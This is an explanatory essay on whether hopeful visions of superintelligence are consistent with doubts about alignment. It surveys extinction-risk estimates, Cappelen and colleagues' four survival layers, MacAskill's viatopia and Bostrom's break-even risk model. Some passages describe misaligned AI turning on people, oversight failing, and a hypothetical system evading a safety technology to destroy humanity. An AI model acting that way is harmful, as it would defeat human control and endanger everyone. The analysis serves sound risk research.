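# Positive visions of advanced AI without a guarantee that superintelligence will go well

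## The question, and how confident people are that superintelligence will go well

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every mental task. It would be much more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as people across most mental work. Whether either would be good for humanity depends heavily on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. An aligned superintelligence could enormously speed up medicine, science and engineering, but a misaligned one could use the same abilities against people. At worst, it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

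Some people who take that danger seriously still write positive visions, which describe a good future with advanced AI as something to aim for. Others find this odd and argue that if nobody can show that superintelligence will go well, the right message is "do not build it". The philosopher William MacAskill has encountered this objection. The two sides disagree partly about confidence in alignment, meaning the probability someone gives to a superintelligence being aligned if people build it at a given time. They also disagree about what a hopeful vision commits its author to, and people on both sides tend to judge this too hastily.

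### What a hopeful vision claims

A vision of this kind can carry four separate claims, and readers often hear all of them when the author has made only one.

- A good future with superintelligence is possible.
- If people build superintelligence, they will probably reach that future.
- Trying to build it now is better than the alternatives, such as waiting or never building it.
- Describing the good future in public does more good than harm.

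A person can believe that superintelligence could go well while giving that outcome only a 2% chance. Even if success is likely, it may be better to wait. Suppose an operation would cure a patient with 80% probability today and 95% probability in five years, when surgeons will know more. If the patient can safely wait, waiting is better. If the patient has six months to live, an operation with a 30% chance may be the right choice. So a high chance of success is not enough to justify trying now, nor is it strictly necessary. The decision depends on the alternatives and on the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which building and not building superintelligence have equal expected value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to model this risk.

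Whether publishing the vision helps is a separate question from whether it is accurate, because the effect depends on how readers react. An accurate picture of a wonderful future might push companies to race towards it, but it might also give voters a reason to insist on caution.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that AI could help create "a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed". They warned that capabilities might develop faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. They assert that a good future is possible but do not say it is likely, and they recommend creating an option to slow down if more time is needed. A critic can fairly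 ask why people with these worries still work for the companies concerned. The signatories answer that no company or country can escape competitive pressure alone. That criticism is about their conduct, though, and the statement itself is consistent.

Authors contradict themselves if they recommend a course while believing that its conditions do not hold. Suppose a writer says that superintelligence will end most disease if researchers solve alignment first, believes they have not solved it, and still urges companies to build superintelligence this year. If the same writer instead urges companies to wait until alignment is solved, the contradiction disappears and the hopeful picture stays the same. In a conditional vision, the author states what must be true before anyone should act on it, and on this account the vision needs no guarantee that superintelligence will go well.

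In a harder case in between, a writer may think that alignment is unsolved today but that researchers will probably solve it on the way to superintelligence, and so recommend carrying on. This is also consistent, as long as the writer really believes researchers will probably solve it and can say what should happen if their work falls behind. Otherwise, the recommendation is the same whether or not the work keeps up.

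### Four ways to survive

"Do not build it" has no guarantee behind it either. A useful way to see this comes from three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, who set out to list the ways humanity might come through. They begin with a two-premise argument for doom. AI systems will become extremely powerful; and if they do, they will destroy humanity. To survive, humanity needs one of the premises to be false, and the philosophers find two ways for each to fail:

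- Technical limits: scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- A ban: humanity prohibits the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI arrives, some of it with destructive goals, and people reliably detect and disable those systems.

They treat these as four layers of safety, like slices of Swiss cheese that each have holes, so doom occurs only if all four fail.

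They consider survival over a few thousand years. They count humanity as not surviving if it goes extinct, if its population shrinks drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. A world where AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in their private lives counts as survival. Most positive visions include much more than that, so even someone who is nearly certain of survival may doubt that a good future will follow.

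None of the four layers looks solid. Cappelen and colleagues challenge the technical limits layer by pointing out that once AI is roughly as able as people, it can help to improve AI, and each improvement then speeds up the next. They add that even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and of weapons might be enough for disaster. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which makes technical limits a poor layer to rely on. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and the fact that humans plan to control these systems, which gives the systems a reason for conflict.

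Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time. Safeguards rely on things that can fail, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand each year, independently of other years, the chance of avoiding disaster for a thousand years would be only about 37%. On this account, success also undermines itself, because developers have every reason to make the systems more powerful as long as they stay safe.

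The remaining option is a ban, which could protect people over thousands of years only if it were an equilibrium, a state of affairs that nobody has sufficient reason to upset. A ban might permit today's systems and forbid stronger ones, but that line is fuzzy. Forbidding all machine learning or, at the extreme, programming languages would draw a clearer line but require giving up more. Governments would first have to agree that AI threatens everyone's existence, then resist the benefits of cheating, both in the middle of a race. Cappelen and colleagues do not think this is hopeless. They mention treaties on chemical weapons, monitoring of the scarce chips that large models need, and the taboo on human cloning as precedents or tools. They also think accidents are among the more likely triggers for a ban, though it would be uncomfortable to rely on them.

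A temporary ban also needs agreement on when to lift it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the main risks and the most promising ways to address each. It predicts that such a survey would currently produce contradictory answers and no clear majority, but that views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that if a ban breaks down, people may still have other ways to save themselves, whereas a failed attempt at superintelligence may leave no chance to recover. I think this argument has real force, though a badly designed ban could also push development towards whoever is least careful, or deprive people of benefits they would otherwise have had. Both options are gambles, and demanding certainty from only one of them doesn't help us decide which is better.

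### Putting numbers on the layers

Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity's position to tossing up to four coins in turn. Heads on any toss means survival, and only a run of four tails means destruction. Write f₁ for the chance that technical limits fail, f₂ for the chance that a ban fails given that technical limits have failed, and so on through alignment (f₃) and oversight (f₄). Then

P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

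If each layer fails with probability 0.5, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each fails with probability 0.9, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The philosophers also invent characters with more mixed opinions. The table shows the chance of success that each character assigns to each layer, and the resulting chance of doom. The last column extends their figures by multiplying only f₃ and f₄, which gives the chance of doom if extremely powerful AI arrives.

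| Outlook | Technical limits | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom overall | Doom if extremely powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

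Because the model multiplies the chances that each layer fails, modest disagreements about each layer become huge ones about the total. The pessimist's figure for doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues think the obstacles to each layer make the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable, and they defend a figure of at least 5% with a short calculation. If technical limits and a ban together have at most an 80% chance of stopping extremely powerful AI, there is at least a 20% chance that neither stops it. To keep doom under 5%, alignment and oversight together must then succeed more than 75% of the time, which is a lot of confidence to place in two unsolved problems.

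The moderate optimist is the most instructive case for judging a positive vision. This person can sincerely report a 6% chance of doom while believing that extremely powerful AI, if built, has a 25% chance of destroying humanity. The overall figure is lower largely because it includes the chance that nobody builds such AI. In a footnote, the philosophers suggest that people choosing a safety strategy may need the probability of doom given that strategy more than the overall probability.

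The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose someone instead judges each of the four layers separately and gives each a 50% chance of failing. The chance of doom is then 6.25% if the layers fail independently, but 50% if they all fail together or not at all. Some causes could make several layers fail at once. A race between companies that defeats a ban would probably also rush alignment work, and Cappelen and colleagues note that conflict between humans and AI makes both alignment and oversight harder.

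One layer of safety can also weaken another. The philosophers imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a stronger system that can evade the technology destroys humanity in 2040. They conclude that preventing an accident may have a hidden downside, not that people should let accidents happen.

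A sceptic can object that the model counts every future outside the four stories as doom. The philosophers allow more stories to be added, and a fifth with an even chance of coming true would cut the moderate optimist's 6.25% chance of doom to about 3%. A deeper limitation is that the inputs are opinions, so people can use the model to work out what their opinions imply but not whether those opinions are sound.

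### What people estimate

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war, and respondents interpreted disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. People also tend to attend such a meeting because they already think the risk is serious.

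AI researchers in general give lower figures. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

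The newest edition of the survey is Grace and colleagues' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which appeared in 2026 but uses answers from December 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online guide to AI scenarios, gives the survey's median as 10%, double the 2023 figure, and notes that the question sets no date.

It is not unusual for a researcher to write hopefully about superintelligence while warning of extinction. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from machines that outperform humans were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a separate survey,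 in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

The lowest figures come from forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Globaia converts these to yearly risks of about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,500, and compares them with the 1 in 10,000 a year that regulators tolerate for an existing dam. Extinction is a narrower outcome than disempowerment, which explains some of the gap between these forecasts and the other surveys. The forecasts may also be out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel that answered in April and May 2026 had, within nine months, raised its expectations of AI's impact. That shift doesn't show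 how far the same people would now change their estimates of extinction risk, though.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the risk from AI that range from 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), he also admitted that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. The second remark may be more informative, since it describes the state of the work and outsiders can argue with it. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, has put the risk at 10–20%, and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports.

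Hinton is right about the main difficulty, which is that no civilisation is known to have built superintelligence, so there is no record against which to check anyone's judgement. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. Answers depend even more on who is asked. A self-selected audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of a question that researchers had answered with 16.2%. And "catastrophe" can mean something far milder than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but the definition of catastrophic included financial losses of more than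 $100 billion.

Critics have singled out the AI Impacts surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This complaint is about priorities and does not settle whether the estimates are too high. AI Impacts maintains in its *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

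The dispute over positive visions depends on confidence in alignment, the chance that a superintelligence would be aligned if people built it at some stated time. None of these groups was giving that estimate, and even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure it. Two researchers may both answer 10% for different reasons. One may expect companies to build superintelligence soon and think it will probably be fine. The other may believe that building it would be fatal, but that governments will probably step in. The first could reasonably write a hopeful essay about the next ten years, while the second would be campaigning for a ban.

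## Viatopia: aiming for a good position instead of a finished utopia

People who disagree about the odds of superintelligence going well can still ask what they would want if it did. William MacAskill asks this in *Viatopia* (2026), the first essay in a series on what society should aim for after superintelligence. The series is published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill thinks the change will be closer in scale to the evolution of *Homo sapiens* than to the steam engine, and too large and fast for people to deal with problems only as they arise. He argues that without an aim, competition between companies and between countries will determine the outcome, and that there is little reason to expect it to be nearly as good as it could be.

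Heads of AI companies describe benefits such as cures for disease and enormous prosperity. MacAskill doesn't think these amount to a vision, because AGI would transform society, not just make people richer and healthier in a familiar world. Safety researchers used to be more ambitious. Laine and Hinder (2024), in *Positive visions for AI*, trace the AI safety movement back to a mailing list whose members discussed colonising the universe. They think hopes shrank as the technology came closer, partly because people who expected extinction focused on preventing it, and partly because people working on policy didn't want to sound like science fiction.

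### Blueprints and small repairs

Viatopia is MacAskill's word for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future without having chosen a particular one. He compares it to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what career to follow but knows that a good education will keep many careers open. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know which way to walk.

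He contrasts this with utopianism, which means working out the ideal society and then aiming for it. Philosophers and novelists have designed ideal societies since Plato's *Republic*, and many of their designs now look dystopian. The designers were confident, but later generations easily saw their mistakes. MacAskill sees no reason to think that people today would do better. He adds that this record is poor even if we ignore the atrocities that people have committed for the sake of utopian ideals.

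The philosopher Karl Popper drew a different lesson from the same record. He recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers tackle the most urgent problems one at a time, in steps small enough that people can notice a mistake and undo it. The futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar idea protopia. Kelly (2026), in *Protopia*, describes a future that gets 1% or 2% better each year. He argues that every invention creates new problems as well as solving old ones, but each round leaves people with slightly more choices. These gains compound, so a world that improves by 1% a year is twice as good after about 70 years.

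MacAskill likes much about this approach but doubts that it can cope with superintelligence. Many huge problems would arrive together, and a rule of fixing the most urgent ones doesn't help much when people disagree about which those are. Someone with a fatal illness might want society to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner, while someone worried about extinction might want to slow it down so that society can become wiser and more secure first. Both could claim to be following Popper's advice. MacAskill also compares the approach to climbing a hill by always stepping upwards. A climber who never goes down may end up on a small hill with a much higher one in view.

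Another difficulty is that piecemeal reform depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them. Kelly accepts that AI will generate the greatest problems anyone has faced, and he relies on another round of innovation to solve them. That is reasonable only if there will be another round, which an existential catastrophe would prevent.

Kelly can reply that he never proposed to leap into superintelligence. He writes that a better world doesn't need a singularity, meaning a sudden technological break with the past, and he wants people to expand their options at every turn. So he and MacAskill often recommend the same things. They differ most over problems that are not yet urgent. Nobody today suffers because governments have failed to agree on who may settle other star systems, so a piecemeal reformer has no reason to spend time on the question. In another essay, Forethought's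 *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill lists delaying decisions about space as one way to keep civilisation's options open.

### What a viatopia would contain

To say what puts a society in a good position, MacAskill borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are the equivalent for a whole society, which would benefit from having them whatever future its members were aiming for. His examples are:

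- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A society could have all of these and still drift somewhere bad, so he adds conditions that would help it steer. People should be able and motivated to reflect on their values. Public debate should let better arguments win over time, and decisions should help people achieve what they value. A wide range of futures should stay possible, and the arrangement should be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional.

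These goods can conflict. The list includes both more technological capability and very low risk, but that capability may be the main source of the risk. The last two conditions also conflict, because an arrangement that nobody can easily overturn has already ruled out some futures. MacAskill does not say in the essay how much of one good to give up for another, which a government would need to know when deciding whether to permit a more powerful AI system.

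An economist might also question his low opinion of what markets would produce by default. If governments prevented monopolies and taxed companies for the harm they do to others, markets might be a kind of viatopia, since nobody has to choose the destination in advance. But the usual theoretical argument for this is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches a point where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. A world with one very rich person and eight billion poor ones can satisfy that description. Markets can lead to a much better result if governments first redistribute wealth, but then much of the improvement comes from the redistribution, which somebody has to decide on.

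Viatopia broadens the "long reflection", an idea that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted earlier. In a long reflection, humanity first makes itself safe from calamity and then takes time to debate what a flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats this as one of several possible viatopias. He no longer wants the idea to require a long period, because superintelligent systems might do so much thinking that the debate would take little calendar time.

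MacAskill also mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which he says could be interpreted as a proposal for viatopia. Nozick imagined many communities, each pursuing its own ideal. People could leave any of them, and no community could impose its ideal on the others. In his own version, MacAskill hopes that people's free choices would let the best societies win out over time.

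The long reflection and Nozick's meta-utopia need different protections. People in a long reflection have to avoid settling big questions too early. People in the meta-utopia need a right to leave their community that even the strongest party can't override. Someone must be able to enforce that right everywhere, which means nobody can leave the enforcer's reach. Superintelligence makes this harder because the enforcer might have to restrain systems far more capable than itself. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, raises the further problem that someone could design digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go.

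### The 50% definition

MacAskill defines viatopia precisely in a footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, which is the same essay under another title. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, so only one possible future in 10,000 would be better.

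The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An "outcome" is the whole history of a society, including how it reached its final state. Someone can therefore give a low score to a history in which a dictator seized power to create a good world, if they think this takes away much of that world's value. For people who don't believe value comes in measurable amounts, MacAskill instead defines a viatopia as a state with a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

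A simple case shows what the main definition requires. Give the best feasible outcome a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0. Let p be the probability of catastrophe and q the average value of all the other futures. The society is a viatopia if

(1 − p) × q ≥ 0.5

If catastrophe has a 30% chance, the futures without one have a 70% chance, so their average value, q, must be at least 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71% of the best. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the average must be at least about 56%, and with a 40% chance, about 83%.

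Under this definition, a society can face a high risk of extinction and still count as a viatopia, as long as its prospects are very good if it survives. That is in tension with MacAskill's own list of goods, which includes "very low levels of catastrophic risk". The definition can also exclude societies that most people would be happy to live in. For example, a peaceful, prosperous world with no risk of catastrophe would not qualify if it would never achieve more than 20% of what was possible, because it would score only 0.2.

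Catastrophe might also be worse than nothing. Suppose that 5 of the 30 percentage points of risk are for a future filled with suffering, as bad as the best outcome is good, with a value of −1. To make up for it, the average value of the futures without catastrophe must rise from 71% to about 79%.

This test applies to a society that already exists, and it takes no account of how dangerous it was to get there. Suppose that companies can build superintelligence now, with a 60% chance of reaching a viatopia worth exactly 50% of the best outcome. In the other 40% of cases, they cause a catastrophe worth nothing. The expected value of going ahead is

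0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The society the plan aims for passes the test, but the decision to pursue it now is worth only 30%. If waiting ten years raised the chance of reaching that society from 60% to 90%, the same plan would be worth 45%. Waiting would then be better unless the delay itself had more than a one-in-three chance of ruining everything.

Applying the definition to today's society is one way to bring the danger back in, because every risk between now and the distant future then counts. With a 40% chance of catastrophe along the way, today's society would be a viatopia only if the futures that avoid catastrophe averaged 83% of the best, as in the earlier calculation. The definition also doesn't require superintelligence. A society that had stopped short of building it, and had become wise and secure enough to decide well about it later, might already qualify, so someone who supports a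 long ban could share MacAskill's aim without contradiction.

It is much harder to see how anyone could tell whether a society had passed. The well-informed observer is imaginary, and the real people closest to that role would probably disagree, as their estimates of extinction risk already do. MacAskill doesn't say who would make the judgement or what should happen if a society failed. The definition therefore can't serve as a condition for launching an AI system, though it does help clarify what people are arguing about.

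### Does the vision need a disclaimer?

When MacAskill shared the essay on an online forum, one reader objected to the whole framing. The reader argued that if the transition could be as momentous as the evolution of life but squeezed into a few years, it must involve immense risks of many kinds. Such a transition would generally be a bad idea, and the priority should be to delay it until people can make it safe and well controlled. The reader suspected that MacAskill basically agreed. If so, the reader said, anyone who publishes a positive vision should state explicitly that it describes a future we should be actively trying to avoid, because readers might otherwise get the wrong idea.

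The reader compared the situation to the period just before the development of nuclear power, including the bomb. Suppose other people are already discussing the risks, and the technology looks likely to arrive. Then it may be worth thinking about how to have a good nuclear future. But many people still don't know about the dangers. A description of the good future could be an "infohazard", meaning information that does harm by spreading, if it doesn't add that the best course is to delay until we are sure of avoiding catastrophe.

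This is a good objection, but it conflates two disclaimers. It is an argument for delaying superintelligence until people can control it, and such a delay is a way of reaching the good future. "We should be trying to avoid this" suits someone who thinks no superintelligence could ever be worth building. For everyone else who accepts the argument, the right disclaimer would be closer to "not yet, and not in this way".

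MacAskill seems to accept much of it. In the Forethought essay on practical steps, he lists "generally trying to slow the intelligence explosion", the rapid progress that could follow once AI systems improve AI. He also proposes making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. In *Viatopia*, though, he raises the choice between speeding up and slowing down only as an example of what piecemeal reform can't settle, and he doesn't say which he prefers. Someone who reads only *Viatopia* learns that the transition "is beginning now" and that society needs a goal for it. He could easily have added a sentence saying that he would like it to go more slowly.

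Another participant in the discussion replied that the calculation changes if the technology is coming anyway. If nobody can stop superintelligence, people should indeed think about how to live with it, or they will leave the planning to whoever builds it. But that is no reason to omit the warning, since people who can't prevent something may still be able to postpone it or make it safer.

The claim that superintelligence is coming anyway also needs evidence, and the nuclear case is a reason to be careful with it. Many scientists joined the American bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one. AI developers themselves talk as if the pace were a choice. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the industry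 must slow down. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called Amodei's proposal to slow the release of frontier models, without pausing it, "worth considering". Neither man proposed stopping, and competitors may ignore them both. Still, it is much easier to defend the claim that superintelligence will arrive at some point than the claim that it will arrive on the present schedule whatever anyone does, and only the second claim would make a call for delay pointless.

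The same participant argued that people act more readily on a goal than on a prohibition. Some therapists ask clients to imagine a perfect day because a clear picture of something better makes the next steps easier to see. Whether hopeful descriptions of AI have this effect has to be tested by experiments, which are discussed later. Even if they do, it matters which steps people see. A reader moved by the thought of a world without disease might campaign for careful institutions or might take a job making AI more powerful. Supporters of delay can also state a goal, such as a world in which nobody builds superintelligence until independent experts can check that it is safe. So the participant's argument may be a good reason to describe something attractive, but it isn't a reason to leave out a disclaimer.

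### When better futures matter as much as survival

The remaining reply is that improving the futures in which humanity survives may be as valuable as making survival more likely. This is the theme of a longer series of essays by MacAskill, in *Better Futures*, who presents the work as complementary to preventing near-term catastrophes such as extinction. His basic model multiplies two quantities. One is the chance that humanity survives (S), and the other is how good the future will be if it does (F), as a share of the best it could be:

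expected value = S × F

Suppose the chance of survival (S) is 75%, and the future, if people survive, is 20% as good as the best possible one (F). The expected value is then 15% of the best possible future. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 20%, while doubling F to 40% without reducing those threats would raise it to 30%. On these numbers, more value is lost in futures where people survive but achieve little than through extinction, and hardly anyone is working to prevent those futures.

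However, doubling the quality of the future is worth more than making survival certain only if humanity already has a better than even chance of surviving. Doubling F adds S × F to the expected value, while making survival certain adds (1 − S) × F. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a moderate optimist who gives a 25% chance of doom if extremely powerful AI arrives. On that estimate, doubling F adds three times as much as making survival certain. Their pessimist gives an 81% chance of doom, which means that making survival certain adds more than four times as much as doubling F.

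This comparison covers how valuable each outcome would be but not how hard it would be to achieve. Doubling the quality of the whole future could be far harder than cutting the risk of extinction by a few percentage points, or easier because so few people have tried. MacAskill considers tractability and neglectedness as well as scale. Still, the comparison shows why the reply persuades people who are fairly confident in alignment and irritates those who are not. To someone who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, work on improving the future seems pointless until that danger is dealt with.

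Even if survival is likely, the reply is about how researchers should divide their time and can't justify hurrying. MacAskill warns that some of his ideas for improving the future might conflict with reducing existential risk, and says people should consider all the effects of their actions. When the two goals conflict, improving the future only helps if people survive.

### A more modest utopianism

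Some people who want humility still use the word "utopia". In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Stephen Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people need visions of utopia too. Cave, a philosopher who directs a centre for the study of AI's future at Cambridge, published the essay in September for a new platform that Google DeepMind researchers helped to start. He wants to learn from the turmoil of the twentieth century, and he recommends a pragmatic utopianism that combines humility with hope. AGI's role would be to help establish the conditions for human flourishing.

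This is close to MacAskill's view despite the different label. MacAskill objects to fixing the end state in advance, and aiming for the *conditions* of flourishing doesn't require that. A utopian of Cave's kind and a viatopian could support most of the same institutions. Their starting points are also similar. Cave's premise is that if AGI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. That is sound advice if the transformation happens, but it doesn't settle whether to begin it now.

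Where Cave's essay appeared can affect what readers take from it. It was published on the DeepMind Institute, a platform whose directors all hold senior positions at Google or Google DeepMind. At its launch, they wrote that they expect the remaining gaps between AI and the human brain to close soon. They also named loss of control over self-improving systems as a potential danger. The Institute says its essays are conversation starters and not Google's official view. That disclaimer tells readers whose opinion they are reading, but the forum reader wanted a disclaimer about whether to build the technology.

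Political writers have defended this sort of hope for other causes. In *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, a review of a new history of utopian thought, McManus (2026) praises utopians who offer "hope without guarantees", which he places between blind optimism and resignation. Reformers have achieved things that nobody could have promised them, but most of them could fail and leave others to try again. People who apply this attitude to AI need to say how they would keep a failure survivable.

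### Destinations, processes and the missing journey

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts existing proposals into five rough groups, which can overlap or follow one another. Viatopia and the long reflection are both "waypoint futures". Each group depends on assumptions that could easily turn out false, and the table lists some of the main ones.

| Group | The hope | What would have to be true |
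|---|---|---|
| Abundance | With so much wealth and such cheap bargaining, cooperation pays better than conflict | Nobody gains a decisive advantage first, and defence is cheaper than attack |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own ideals, and anyone can leave | Someone can enforce the right to leave, even against much more capable actors |
| Waypoint futures | People keep their options open until they know more | Learning more is worth the cost of delay, and the institutions that protect choice do not become permanent themselves |
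| Cosmic bargains | AI systems take most of the universe, and humanity keeps a secure share | Humanity has some leverage, or the AI systems offer a deal for reasons of their own |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | AI can do this without distorting what people want |

The survey also distinguishes visions that specify a destination from those that specify a "generator", a process that should produce good results without defining them in advance. A cosmic bargain is a destination because it fixes who gets what. Liberal pluralism and viatopia are processes. People who choose the wrong destination may reach it and regret it, whereas a process gives them some chance to notice a mistake and change course.

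Viatopia has a real advantage if people are wrong about what is good, because a society that keeps its options open can correct that mistake. But people might also be wrong about whether an AI system will do what they intend, and keeping an open mind about values doesn't help if a misaligned superintelligence has already taken the decisions away from them. So although viatopia doesn't require anyone to know the best future, it still depends on people keeping their ability to choose throughout the development of superintelligence.

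*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that most visions describe a stable final arrangement but give little detail about the years before it, when AI is advancing quickly, institutions are unfinished and power is still contested. Even people who expect abundance later might fight for position before it arrives. This gap is a particular problem for viatopia, in which a society is supposed to become safe before it makes big, irreversible decisions. Becoming safe may itself require irreversible decisions about world government or which AI systems to allow, and those are among the things people were meant to reflect on first.

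It is also unclear who could declare the reflection finished, or what would stop a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent. Constitutions offer a partial answer, since a country can make its basic rules hard to change without making them unchangeable. But that works best when no one is strong enough to ignore the constitution, which might no longer be true once superintelligence exists.

A survey like this can't prove that nobody will fill the gap. Plan A in the *AI 2040* scenario, for instance, has a transition built on delay. Some useful work can also start before people agree on a destination. Better tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking that others keep their promises would help with almost every vision in the table, and would also help governments that wanted to enforce a ban.

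## Bostrom's timing model: how much risk a good outcome could justify

A good future may be worth reaching even if the way there is dangerous, so anyone with a positive vision has to ask how much danger it could justify. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make existential risk from AI a serious subject, tries to calculate this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, given that it might kill them or let them live for centuries.

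Bostrom answers from a person-affecting view, which counts only how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. The impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people. The choice of view matters enormously because extinction would prevent all of those future lives. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside because of length, and that he may never write it.

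### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks people today, in deciding whether to build superintelligence, are like a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it works, they gain many years in better health. Some writers instead compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, but someone offered a revolver can stay safe by refusing to play.

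Ageing is the main disease in this comparison. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He adds that superintelligence might help prevent wars and stop engineered pandemics, so refusing it isn't a safe option even for the young and healthy.

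### Break-even risk

The simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Suppose a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. If it doesn't, people's remaining life expectancy rises from L₀ to L₁. The average person can then expect (1 − x) × L₁ more years with a launch and L₀ more years without one. These are equal when

x = 1 − L₀ ÷ L₁

which is the break-even risk.

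Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom rounds the difference to 40 years. He supposes that after a successful launch, everyone's chance of dying stays at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007, rounded). The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

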